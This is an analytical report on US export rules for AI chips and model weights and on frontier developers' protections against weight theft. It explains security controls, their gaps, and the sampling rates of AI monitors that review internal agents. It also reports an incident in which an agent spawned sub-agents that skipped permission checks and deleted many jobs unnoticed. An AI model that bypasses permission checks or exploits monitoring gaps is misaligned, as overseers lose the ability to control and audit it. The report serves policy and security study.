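On 19 November 2026, BIS's rule on remote access to AI chips finally removed ECCN 4E091 and the provision on weights trained abroad. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, the rule also removed the licence exception for weights and the data-centre authorisation. Katten's alert *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also lists the data-centre authorisation among the parts rescinded.

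Supplement No. 10 appears to have no remaining legal force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists Part 748, which contained the supplement, among the parts it amended in November. A company had to comply with the supplement only if it held the data-centre authorisation or received weights under the exception, and BIS has ended both. Even if some of the supplement's wording remains in the regulations, no company now has to meet it to export weights.

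### The case for the rule

BIS argued mainly that losing a weight file, unlike losing a chip, is permanent and lets the thief make any number of copies. It makes sense to set security conditions before such a file leaves the country, because a later penalty would not undo the loss.

The control on weights was also narrow. BIS left out open models, models below the threshold and customers who used a model over the internet. US developers could still use their own data centres in most of the world if they secured them. Only the few companies that train closed models above the threshold would have had to meet the conditions.

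The security conditions also set a minimum that competition could not lower. A developer that spends heavily on guarding its weights may fall behind one that spends the money on chips, and customers can hardly tell which is more secure. A legal requirement would have imposed similar costs on both, at least for their foreign sites.

### The case against it

The rule did little to prevent theft inside the United States, and it protected copies of weights held abroad better than the originals. BIS could attach conditions to an export or to its data-centre authorisation, but it set no security standard for a developer that kept its weights in the United States and never applied for the authorisation. Supplement No. 10 would not have required such a developer to secure its servers in Virginia against a state actor.

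The threshold was also likely to become outdated quickly. Better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability, and the note on open models would have raised the threshold whenever someone released a strong open model. Together, these could have left BIS controlling very few models, and not necessarily the most dangerous ones. BIS could have amended the entry, but the rule's slow end suggests that such changes can take a long time.

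Allied governments had reason to object to the list of 18, because it excluded companies based on where they were headquartered, regardless of their security. A German company could receive controlled weights under the exception, but a Polish company could not, even if it met every condition in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18.

BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody knows how many licences it would have granted, what compliance would have cost or whether the output limits would have worked in a busy data centre. The security conditions came partly from established standards, which is some evidence that companies could have met them, but the six-month test was new.

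The objections are strongest against the list of countries and the fixed threshold, and much weaker against the security conditions. BIS could have dropped the list but still required anyone sending the weights of a leading closed model abroad to secure the receiving site. In November 2026 it kept other parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, including, according to Morrison Foerster, a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of a rule on foreign-made chips. BIS kept no general security condition for weights, and it now controls model exports by writing to individual companies.

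## 2025 and 2026: what developers' own security programmes achieve

While BIS was not enforcing its security conditions, each developer decided how well to protect its weights. The leading developers publish frameworks that set out the dangers they test their models for and the safeguards they will apply. Anthropic is unusually specific about which thieves it expects to stop, and state actors that target the company directly are not among them.

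### Which attackers the companies plan for

Anthropic gives stronger protection, which it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), to any model that could give meaningful help with one of the threats it worries about most, such as the production of biological weapons. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says the ASL-3 safeguards aim to protect weights against "most attackers", including cybercriminals and corporate spies. It excludes three groups:

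- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for instance with a new kind of attack or by recruiting an employee;
- about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state;
- sophisticated insiders.

The third group, sophisticated insiders, is larger than it sounds because Anthropic defines it by access, not skill. It includes any insider who has persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. A researcher with no hacking skills counts if her job involves the weights, as does an employee who can open weights as freely as Linwei Ding could open Google's chip designs. RAND's SL3 should stop such insiders, so a developer can meet ASL-3 without reaching SL3.

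Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale. According to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company raised its security standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state actors. The new version dates from 17 April 2026, according to an update to a post by Google DeepMind (2025). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* deals separately with security for models that could automate AI research, so SL2+ may not be its standard for every model.

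OpenAI's position is less clear. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks dangerous capabilities, but AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the company for not discussing which attackers it planned to withstand. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a section on security risk management.

| Developer | Attackers it plans to stop | State actors | What triggers stronger measures |
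|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most non-state attackers and insiders without access to weights | Excluded if they target the company specifically | A model that could meaningfully help with a priority threat |
| Google DeepMind, for misuse risks | Insiders and well-resourced non-state actors | Not part of SL2+ | A "tracked" capability level, then a "critical" one |
| OpenAI, in its 2025 framework | Not specified, according to AI Lab Watch | Not specified | A dangerous capability in a tracked category |

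OpenAI's trigger became relevant in August 2026, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Less than two weeks later, it was tightening network access and permissions across its research systems and had paused its largest planned training run of one type, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI took these steps after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test. They were mainly meant to contain a model, but narrower permissions and network access also make theft harder.

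Meta and xAI also have frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists both among 12 companies whose policies cover accountability and how the company will update the policy. Those provisions do not establish which thieves a company could keep out.

### How the main controls work

Anthropic lists ten notable controls for weights in its February report. The most important ones are easiest to explain with an example of an attempted theft. Suppose a state actor wants to steal a 2.8-terabyte weight file and begins by sending an engineer a link to a fake login page.

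**Hardware-held keys.** The engineer logs in with a small device that holds a secret key, which never leaves it. The genuine site sends the device a random number to sign and return. The device signs only for the web address where she registered it, so the fake page gets nothing it can use. The attacker might still steal the temporary token that keeps her logged in. Anthropic limits this by making privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour. It also rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even when the credentials are valid.

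**Separated environments.** The attacker might take over the engineer's laptop instead. Anthropic lets only pre-approved software run on staff devices, which blocks much malware. An attacker who gets past that must still find a permitted route from the laptop to the separate part of the network that holds the weights, and the company can check and log traffic on that route. Storage rules also prevent anyone from saving weights outside the protected area. Researchers need to move code in and results out every day, and the exceptions that allow this are the weak points.

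**Two-person approval.** Next, the attacker requests access to the weights in the engineer's name. A second employee has to approve the request, and should ask why the engineer needs it. This check fails if the second employee approves dozens of requests a week out of habit, or if the attacker controls both accounts. It also does little to stop people with standing access.

Limits on outbound bandwidth slow an attacker who has reached the model file. At an illustrative cap of 10 megabits a second, 2.8 terabytes would take about 26 days to copy out. If an analyst noticed the transfer after a week, the attacker would have roughly a quarter of the file, which would not work as a model. The delay helps only if the developer is monitoring for theft. A determined attacker would also look for the fast links that the developer uses to copy models between its own data centres.

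**Insider-threat monitoring** uses software to flag unusual behaviour in centrally collected logs, which an analyst then investigates. The software might flag an engineer who opens the weight store at three in the morning for the first time. Theft that resembles ordinary work is much harder to spot, as Google found with Ding. Employees now delegate work to AI agents, which can act with the employees' permissions, so companies have to monitor the agents too.

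### Which controls help with export compliance

Developers install these controls to stop theft, but several also create records that an export auditor would want. The table is inferred from how the controls work and from the legal tests for exports and releases.

| Control | Useful export record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | Who requested access, who agreed, when, and to what | The requester's citizenship and residence |
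| Separated environments | The people and machines admitted to controlled data | Files that somebody saved in the wrong place |
| Insider monitoring | Which files each person actually opened | Conversations and meetings |
| Hardware-held keys | Whose device opened the session | What the person then read |
| Bandwidth limits | The size and destination of large transfers | Small files, such as a chip drawing |

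The monitoring logs are probably the most valuable, because both BIS and the State Department distinguish between being able to open a file and opening it. Approval records come next, but only if the company links them to its personnel records. A second employee who approves a request normally considers whether the colleague needs the data, not whether she needs a licence. Adding a question about licensing to the approval form would take little work, and would alert the "unlicensed but secure" firm in the earlier table to the problem before it broke the law.

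Bandwidth limits contribute least, since a release inside the United States may involve no outbound traffic at all.

### How far Anthropic says its protection goes

Alongside its scale, RAND (2024) recommended several measures for developers to adopt first, including fewer authorised staff, hardened interfaces, insider-threat programmes and confidential computing. None was in wide use, but RAND considered all of them feasible within a year. Anthropic adopted some in time for its first ASL-3 model in May 2025, when it described bandwidth limits, two-party authorisation and control of the software on staff devices. Confidential computing is not among the ten controls in the February 2026 report, but Anthropic calls these only its "notable" controls, so the list may not be complete.

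Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August 2026, again excluded sophisticated insiders and state actors with new attack methods from its security claims, and added that no leading developer currently meets the standard of protecting against them, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic knows its own systems far better than its competitors', so its statement about itself is stronger evidence than its statement about them.

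Anthropic gave three reasons why protecting its model weights is getting harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies. Attackers benefit from better AI models faster than defenders can improve their systems. And as Anthropic makes it harder to misuse or imitate its models through the normal service, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

The first reason resembles an older criticism. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the cloud company that hosts them. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, which the post interpreted as including teams at Anthropic's cloud providers. It argued that Anthropic was unlikely to withstand them and had therefore probably broken its promise. The argument concerns what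 a cloud company could do and is not evidence that one had tried to steal weights.

The August report also shows gaps in monitoring. Anthropic uses AI models to review what AI agents do inside the company. According to ai.rud.is, a reviewing model checks 25 per cent of the potentially harmful actions by the most common coding agents, but only 0.2 per cent of most other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. If Anthropic sampled each action independently at the lower rate, an agent could take about 350 actions before the chance that any had been reviewed reached 50 per cent. The reviewing model would also have to recognise the action as a problem.

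In one incident, Anthropic was not logging an employee's AI use when the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of these deleted many jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents because of the deletion, not through monitoring, and quietly copying a file would not have caused such obvious damage. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

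Another incident is more encouraging about the security of weights. In April 2026, contractors at outside data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of discovering it. The key let them query the models but gave them no access to the weights.

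Contractor vetting was weaker than Anthropic's other controls. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people who had worked on its human-feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic found that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable group of people seeking biological or chemical weapons. A state would presumably have found it even easier to place someone on the platforms, though that person could only have used the models.

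Anthropic also disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that it does not plan to release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) points out that Anthropic's weight security was still at ASL-3 and argues that the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad. Researchers still need access to an unreleased model, and they are the insiders ASL-3 excludes from the threats it covers.

Anthropic plans to complete "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers by the time AI doubles the pace of AI progress. It also plans to log all critical development work by then and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and models. Anthropic itself will have to recognise when AI has doubled the pace of progress, and a state may want the weights well before that happens.

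### The ratings reported in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper relied on two unnamed sources. Reuters, in a story carried by Daily Sabah, said it could not independently verify the report and that neither company had immediately answered its questions.

One named expert, Brianna Rosen, agreed with the rating. Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the companies' security, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. It is unclear whether she had seen the same assessments, so her opinion may not be fully independent.

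The rating is also consistent with what Anthropic had already published, since its ASL-3 standard does not aim to protect against insiders whom SL3 is meant to stop. OpenAI has disclosed less about which attackers it plans for, so there is less to compare the rating with.

In the replies reported by ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), neither company disputed the rating. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats needed more investment and co-operation between government and industry. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

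If the rating is correct, an ordinary criminal would probably fail to steal either company's weights, while a capable intelligence service would have a good chance. RAND estimated, for example, that an attack exploiting a flaw in the software that runs the model had a less than 20 per cent chance of success if carried out by an amateur and a more than 80 per cent chance if carried out by the most capable state.

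### Scoring the frameworks

A developer can have strong security and a vague policy, or the reverse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (December 2025), examined developers' policies. SaferAI had already published ratings of AI companies.

The researchers drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and weighted each one. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process. The researchers scored 12 companies on every criterion, and supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and an explanation so that outsiders could check it. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere came last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice of every other company would have scored 54 per cent.

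These percentages do not measure how hard it is to steal weights. Security against theft is only one part of the section on reducing risks, and Stelling and colleagues scored whether a company had made a commitment in writing, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it.

Their comments on wording are more relevant to security. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, and they tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them. Outsiders cannot easily show that a company has broken such a promise. Only Anthropic, G42, Cohere and Microsoft received any credit for having a senior executive responsible for risk, which implies that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored zero on this. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

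Vague commitments also reduce a company's legal risk. Under California's SB-53, a large developer must publish its framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it. A company that promises two-person approval for all access to weights could easily break that promise, so it faces a much greater risk of fines than one that promises "appropriate" controls. Unless a law also sets minimum content for frameworks, it may discourage the precise commitments that would be most useful.

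### Work towards SL4 and SL5

Anthropic distinguishes between what it will do alone and what it thinks every developer should have to do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that its recommendations for the industry refer to RAND's SL4 and call for protection against insiders, including the chief executive. That is far beyond ASL-3. Under such a rule, the system should block an engineer from copying the weights to a laptop even if the chief executive ordered it.

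Besides the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, developers can draw on NIST's control overlays for AI. An overlay is a set of controls chosen from NIST's general catalogue of security controls and adapted to one kind of system. An overlay for weights could, for example, add the limit on outbound data that the defence contractors' standard lacks. Overlays are guidance, so a developer would have to follow one only if a contract or regulation required it.

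Requirements for the upper levels will depend partly on hardware that does not yet exist in a suitable form. *AI Security Priorities* ranks projects using the views of more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. Confidential computing came fourth for importance and a tamper-proof "secure weight module" came eighth. The module would hold the weights and release only the model's outputs. In principle, it could work like this:

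1. The developer encrypts the weights so that only a key inside the module can open them.
2. The module decrypts them behind a sealed boundary.
3. A user's text goes in, the model runs inside, and only the answer comes out. No command exists to read the weights, even for an administrator.
4. If someone opens the casing or alters the software, the module erases the key.

Confidential computing protects the weights from the machine's owner, but the developer's software still runs in the protected area and may contain a flaw that leaks the weights. A module that could do only one job would leave fewer places for such a flaw. It would also reduce the number of insiders able to steal the weights, since engineers could keep the model running without being able to copy it.

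A model with trillions of weights is difficult to seal because it runs across many chips, and the sealed boundary has to enclose all of them and the connections between them. The module would also suit finished models much better than research, because researchers need to inspect and change the weights. It would not stop customers from training another model on the model's answers.

The experts ranked the projects quite differently for cost-effectiveness. The top six include specifications for top-tier security testing, incident response plans and better information sharing, but no hardware. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from some of these recommendations. They disclosed this, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether it had influenced the results.

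A secure site also protects only the copies of a model stored there. Anthropic runs versions of its models for national-security customers in Amazon's secret and top-secret clouds, where every user needs a security clearance. In February 2026, the most capable of these was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also sold through ordinary commercial clouds. A state actor that wanted most of that model's abilities could have tried to steal a commercial copy instead.

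### Should the government require state-grade security?

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argues that the United States should treat the riskiest models like nuclear facilities. He proposes government-audited data centres, vetting and clearances for staff, and a classification system that would make models and the methods for building them state secrets. Developers of low-risk models would have almost no new duties. He cites a Gladstone AI report that found serious weaknesses throughout the leading developers, including vulnerability to attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. That example concerns sabotage, but a data centre that is so easy to disable may also be poorly defended against theft.

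Theft of a model could do more harm now than when he wrote. By December 2026, US officials were warning that discoveries by leading AI companies threatened some of the encryption that protects banks and governments, although they said the danger was neither immediate nor widespread. A state that stole a model capable of such discoveries could use it to read encrypted traffic it had already collected.

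Advocates also doubt that companies will spend enough without being told to. A developer whose weights are stolen bears the commercial loss, but not the harm a hostile state could do to others with them. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more", according to Gupta.

Developers' good intentions have evidently not been enough to protect their models from the most capable attackers. Supporters of a light touch, as Arnold describes them, argue that companies already have strong reasons to be careful, because they do not want China to dominate AI or their own technology to cause a catastrophe. The evidence from 2026 counts against this argument, because Anthropic says openly that it cannot stop the most capable attackers and continues to train stronger models, although that does not make it careless.

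The objection about slower research is more serious. Rosen said that stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening supply chains and limiting employees' access, all of which could delay new models. Suppose a US developer is six months ahead of its Chinese rivals. If new security rules slowed it by 10 per cent, it would lose about 2.4 months of that lead over two years. A single theft of weights could wipe out all six months, at least until the next model. On these invented figures, the rules would preserve more of the lead if they prevented a theft that otherwise had more than a 40 per cent chance of happening. If the rules slowed the developer by 25 per cent, it would lose its whole lead without any theft. The argument therefore depends largely on how much the rules would slow research, and nobody has published a good measurement of this.

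Classification could be especially harmful in this respect because US security clearances are generally open only to citizens, so developers would have to move many foreign researchers off their most advanced work. BIS deliberately avoided this effect in January 2025 by exempting most developers' employees from the deemed-export rules on weights.

Cost is a weaker objection for companies that spend billions of dollars on training than for smaller developers. Some measures may make sense for the country but not for any one company, which is why *AI Security Priorities* recommends public investment in them. Arnold also wants the government to share the expense.

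Developers also lack intelligence agencies' secret knowledge of foreign attack methods. Rosen argued that the companies need classified threat assessments and specialised help from the government. This is a reason for the government to take part, and it does not count against requiring SL4. However, officials would have to grant security clearances to some of the developers' security staff and brief them before holding the companies to that level.

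In a softer proposal that June, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) suggested binding duties for leading developers to test models for catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced those risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency. Arnold had objected to an earlier, milder proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, arguing that transparency does not keep spies out.

Requiring developers to reach SL3 soon, including protection against insiders with access to weights, would be much easier to defend than requiring SL5 immediately. The two developers with reported ratings are already close to SL3, and the main controls exist. An immediate SL5 requirement would be unworkable, because no developer can meet it and secure data centres take years to build. That construction time is a good reason to set the dates for SL4 early, so that developers can design their next data centres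 to meet it.

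## 2025 and 2026: security conditions on AI chips and data centres abroad

Developers often run their models in data centres that other companies own, some of them abroad. In January 2025, Supplement No. 10 set conditions for foreign sites holding model weights, but BIS never enforced them. Its newer conditions apply to the chips instead. Most cover who buys the chips and who rents time on them, and few address whether a thief could copy a model from the site.

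### Approvals for the Gulf

The United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed a framework for AI cooperation in May 2025. According to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026), approvals for UAE buyers depended on the country's commitment to make matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States. That November, the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Export licences are generally confidential, so any detailed security terms in them may not be public.

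In July 2026 BIS replaced individual licences for some UAE buyers with a public list. The rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) describes as generally reserved for close allies and partners. That move alone would have ended the licence requirement that BIS was enforcing on advanced chips for the UAE. BIS kept the requirement but exempted these recipients:

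- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries;
- G42 and Core42, another Emirati AI company, until 6 April 2027.

G42 and Core42 must become US companies by that date or apply to stay on the list. Other companies can apply by asking BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS says it will consider an applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record", but it has not said what a data centre would have to show. National Law Review's article calls the process "undefined".

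The rule sets no cybersecurity standard for companies that receive chips without a licence, and no schedule for inspecting their data centres. Its reporting terms cover shipments. Exporters must keep records, and they must file export data when they use the licence exception that the rule opens to approved recipients. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to stop goods from being diverted, but checking for missing chips would not necessarily reveal that someone had copied a file from them.

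BIS did consider physical security in one respect, as the listed US companies no longer need a licence to import security equipment, such as thermal imaging cameras, for their UAE data centres. The rule makes this equipment easier to buy but does not require anyone to install it.

### January 2026: H200-class chips for China

BIS had already asked for more information about security in its rule of 15 January 2026 on chips for China (Federal Register, 2026). Until then, applications to send advanced AI chips to China faced a presumption of denial. BIS now considers applications case by case if the chip is below two performance limits and the exporter makes a series of certifications.

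The first limit is a total processing performance (TPP) of less than 21,000. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of 15,832, according to an article in the National Law Review (2026). That corresponds to 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, far over the limit.

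The other limit is a memory bandwidth of less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. A chip has to read a model's weights from memory repeatedly as it produces text, so slow memory can limit how fast it produces text even if it calculates quickly.

The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Exports to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia still face a presumption of denial, so the company could have a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in China than for one in Malaysia.

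Several of the certifications protect supply in the United States. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay orders from US customers or use factory capacity needed to make their chips. For each product, the total computing power shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of the total shipped to US customers. An exporter that had shipped 100,000 H200s to US customers could send up to 50,000 to China and Macau.

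The remaining certifications concern the buyer:

| Subject | What the exporter must provide |
|---|---|
| End use | Confirmation that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons use |
| Customer checks | A description of how the buyer will keep prohibited users from renting the chips remotely |
| Remote users | A list of intended users from China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela |
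| Physical security | A description of the measures at the buyer's site |
| Weights | Verification of an undertaking by buyers that rent out the chips, and by their customers |

### The laboratory tests the chip

An independent laboratory must also examine every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the country, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It chooses a sample from each batch and checks that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claimed. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

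These tests establish what is being shipped, and the laboratory does not check the buyer's site. In its summary of the rule, BIS wrote that the recipient must have "demonstrated sufficient security procedures", but the certification requires only that the exporter "describe the physical security" of the buyer. It names no standard, does not mention cybersecurity measures such as log-ins or encryption, and does not require an outside assessor to visit. An exporter could apparently satisfy it by accurately reporting that the site has a fence and two guards, although BIS could refuse the licence if it found that inadequate.

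BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by any methods it considers appropriate. It can easily question the exporter in California, but inspecting a data centre in Shanghai would in practice require the Chinese government's cooperation.

### The undertaking about weights

The January rule mentions model weights once. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer and its customers will not transfer weights trained on the chips without BIS's authorisation or to anyone not disclosed in the licence application. The buyer and its customers must also not give military and other prohibited users remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

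BIS created ECCN 4E091 mainly to keep US developers' weights out of China, whereas the undertaking restricts what companies in China do with weights they have trained themselves. The undertaking does not protect a US developer whose model has been stolen, because the thief did not train that model on the licensed chips.

The undertaking also has a large gap, because it applies only where the buyer or end user rents out computing power. A Chinese developer that buys H200s only to train its own models appears to fall outside it, although the ban on military end uses still applies.

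It is unclear whether a company bound by the undertaking could publish its weights. Publishing would transfer them to everyone, including people not disclosed in the application, so the undertaking, read literally, would require BIS's permission. The EAR does not cover published weights, but that does not necessarily release a company from an undertaking it gave in order to get chips. This matters because Chinese developers often release their models openly, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3. BIS would also struggle to enforce the undertaking if a company passed its weights on privately, because the copy would leave no trace outside the two companies' own systems.

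### November 2026: limits on renting computing power

Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips could still rent them in other countries. According to the National Law Review article, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips in the early 2020s, as data centres there served customers in China.

BIS responded with the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to its announcement (BIS, 2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing chip controls.

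The main provision is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the site gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million units of TPP. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. The threshold equals about 758 H100s or H200s, which each have a TPP of 15,832. Fewer of the newer chips are needed to reach it, at 334 B200s or 223 B300s.

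A cluster of 758 H100s, using 16-bit numbers and running at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed, would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that was the threshold in ECCN 4E091. A Chinese company would have to rent many such clusters at once to train a leading model in a reasonable time, which is presumably why BIS also counts linked sites together.

**Linked data centres** are sites that work as a single system, sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data between them. The connection can be purely digital. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Norway and another 400 at a linked site in Japan, the total of 800 is over the threshold.

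According to Katten, the rule also covers indirect access, in which a customer from outside the restricted countries trains models for a company from one of them or provides models to it. It would therefore cover a Singaporean start-up that rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a company in Beijing, even if the Beijing company never uses the chips itself.

BIS says an older provision, section 744.23, already requires a licence when a restricted company remotely uses more than 50 per cent of a data centre's computing power. The two tests can produce different results, as these invented examples show.

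| Data centre | H100s rented to one Chinese company | Licence under 744.24 | Licence under BIS's reading of 744.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s in Norway | 300 | No | No |
| 1,000 H100s in Norway | 600 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 H100s in Japan | 1,000 | Yes | No |
| 2,000 H100s in Japan | 1,500 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 H100s in Ohio | 6,000 | No, because nobody has exported the chips | No, for the same reason |

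The last row means that a Chinese company can rent more computing power in Ohio than it could rent in Norway without the chip supplier needing a licence.

Section 744.24 has an exception for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social networks. Katten points out that BIS contradicted itself here. The provision exempts these systems if the supplier sends BIS certain information, but the introduction to the rule says that their operators will need a licence after 90 days.

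### What exporters and data centres must check

A chip exporter rarely knows who will rent the chips, so BIS expects the exporter to obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers and be able to produce it on request. The information must cover whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls any of those customers.

If a data centre refuses to provide this, or cannot, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. Before the rule, a seller might have preferred not to ask, but it now has a strong reason to insist because it can lose the sale without an answer.

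BIS chose a test based on ownership, which is broader than one based on headquarters, so that companies could not escape the rule by restructuring. For example, a Chinese group could move a subsidiary's headquarters to Singapore and sell the subsidiary to the group's founder. The subsidiary would no longer have a Chinese parent company, but ownership records should show who controls it. It is less clear whether such control alone triggers the licence requirement. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that it does, while most other law firms describe a test based on headquarters.

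These duties continue after delivery. A data centre that later starts to serve restricted companies above the threshold needs BIS's permission, even if it bought the chips second-hand. When a supplier ships without a licence, it must tell the recipient about this requirement, according to another article in the National Law Review (2026).

BIS added a separate licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with a US headquarters or US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. The report identifies the parties, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity, but does not describe the security of the site.

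### The 90-day deadline

Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions", according to the wording Morrison Foerster quotes. These restrictions could make it hard for them to buy their next generation of chips.

WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition these licences would lift. Applying could be risky, because an operator that rents most of its data centre's capacity to a Chinese company would be telling BIS about an arrangement that BIS considers a violation of section 744.23. BIS says such companies should disclose the arrangement voluntarily. The operator has to weigh the risk of applying against losing access to new chips.

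### Is renting out a computer an export?

A data centre in Singapore with a customer in Shanghai could reasonably have relied on BIS's older advice that providing computing capacity falls outside the EAR.

BIS can argue that it still controls the chips and not the service. An exporter needs a licence for the hardware because of its end use, and export law has long restricted goods on that basis. For example, a machine tool that needs no licence for a car factory may need one for a missile factory. Under the EAR, a transfer within a foreign country includes a change in an item's end use. On this argument, a data centre that switches 1,000 chips from a Norwegian bank to a Chinese AI company has made a transfer, even though the chips have not moved. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the rule describes the new control as "a logical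 extension of existing controls".

WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule. The main argument against BIS's authority is that the agency supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to remote access through cloud services, which suggests it thought it needed a new law. Congress has not passed the bill.

BIS says that section 744.23 has covered data centres used mainly by restricted companies since 2023. This claim is harder to defend than its rule for the future, because the 2023 text restricted chips "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not state that this included renting the chips to one. In guidance of May 2026, BIS confirmed that a Chinese company's site in Singapore or Malaysia still needed a licence to receive advanced chips (Mondaq, 2026). However, NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip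 Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

An operator that read all of this before November 2026 could have concluded in good faith that its rentals were lawful. If BIS tried to punish the operator for those rentals, BIS's published advice would give it a strong defence. That defence would be much weaker for rentals that began after 19 November.

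### What the terms do for weights stored abroad

A US developer that keeps a copy of its newest closed model at a US cloud company's data centre in Malaysia needs no weights-specific licence unless BIS has written to it. The cloud company can receive its chips without a licence as long as the supplier files the monthly reports. Neither company has to meet a federal standard for protecting the model at that site unless another contract or licence imposes one.

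The customer checks may help a little. A state actor might rent a server in the same building to look for a flaw in the software that separates customers, and a search of ownership records could expose its front company. But section 744.24 does not ban Chinese customers below the threshold, and a front company with a convincing owner in Dubai would probably pass. The checks establish who rents the computers, so they would not stop an outsider with a stolen password or a technician recruited by a foreign service.

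The threshold is also far too high to stop someone from running a stolen model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so six servers with eight chips each would hold a 2.8-terabyte model with about a terabyte to spare. Those 48 chips are about 6 per cent of the threshold. A thief could rent them through an ordinary account, although the cloud provider might notice what he was running.

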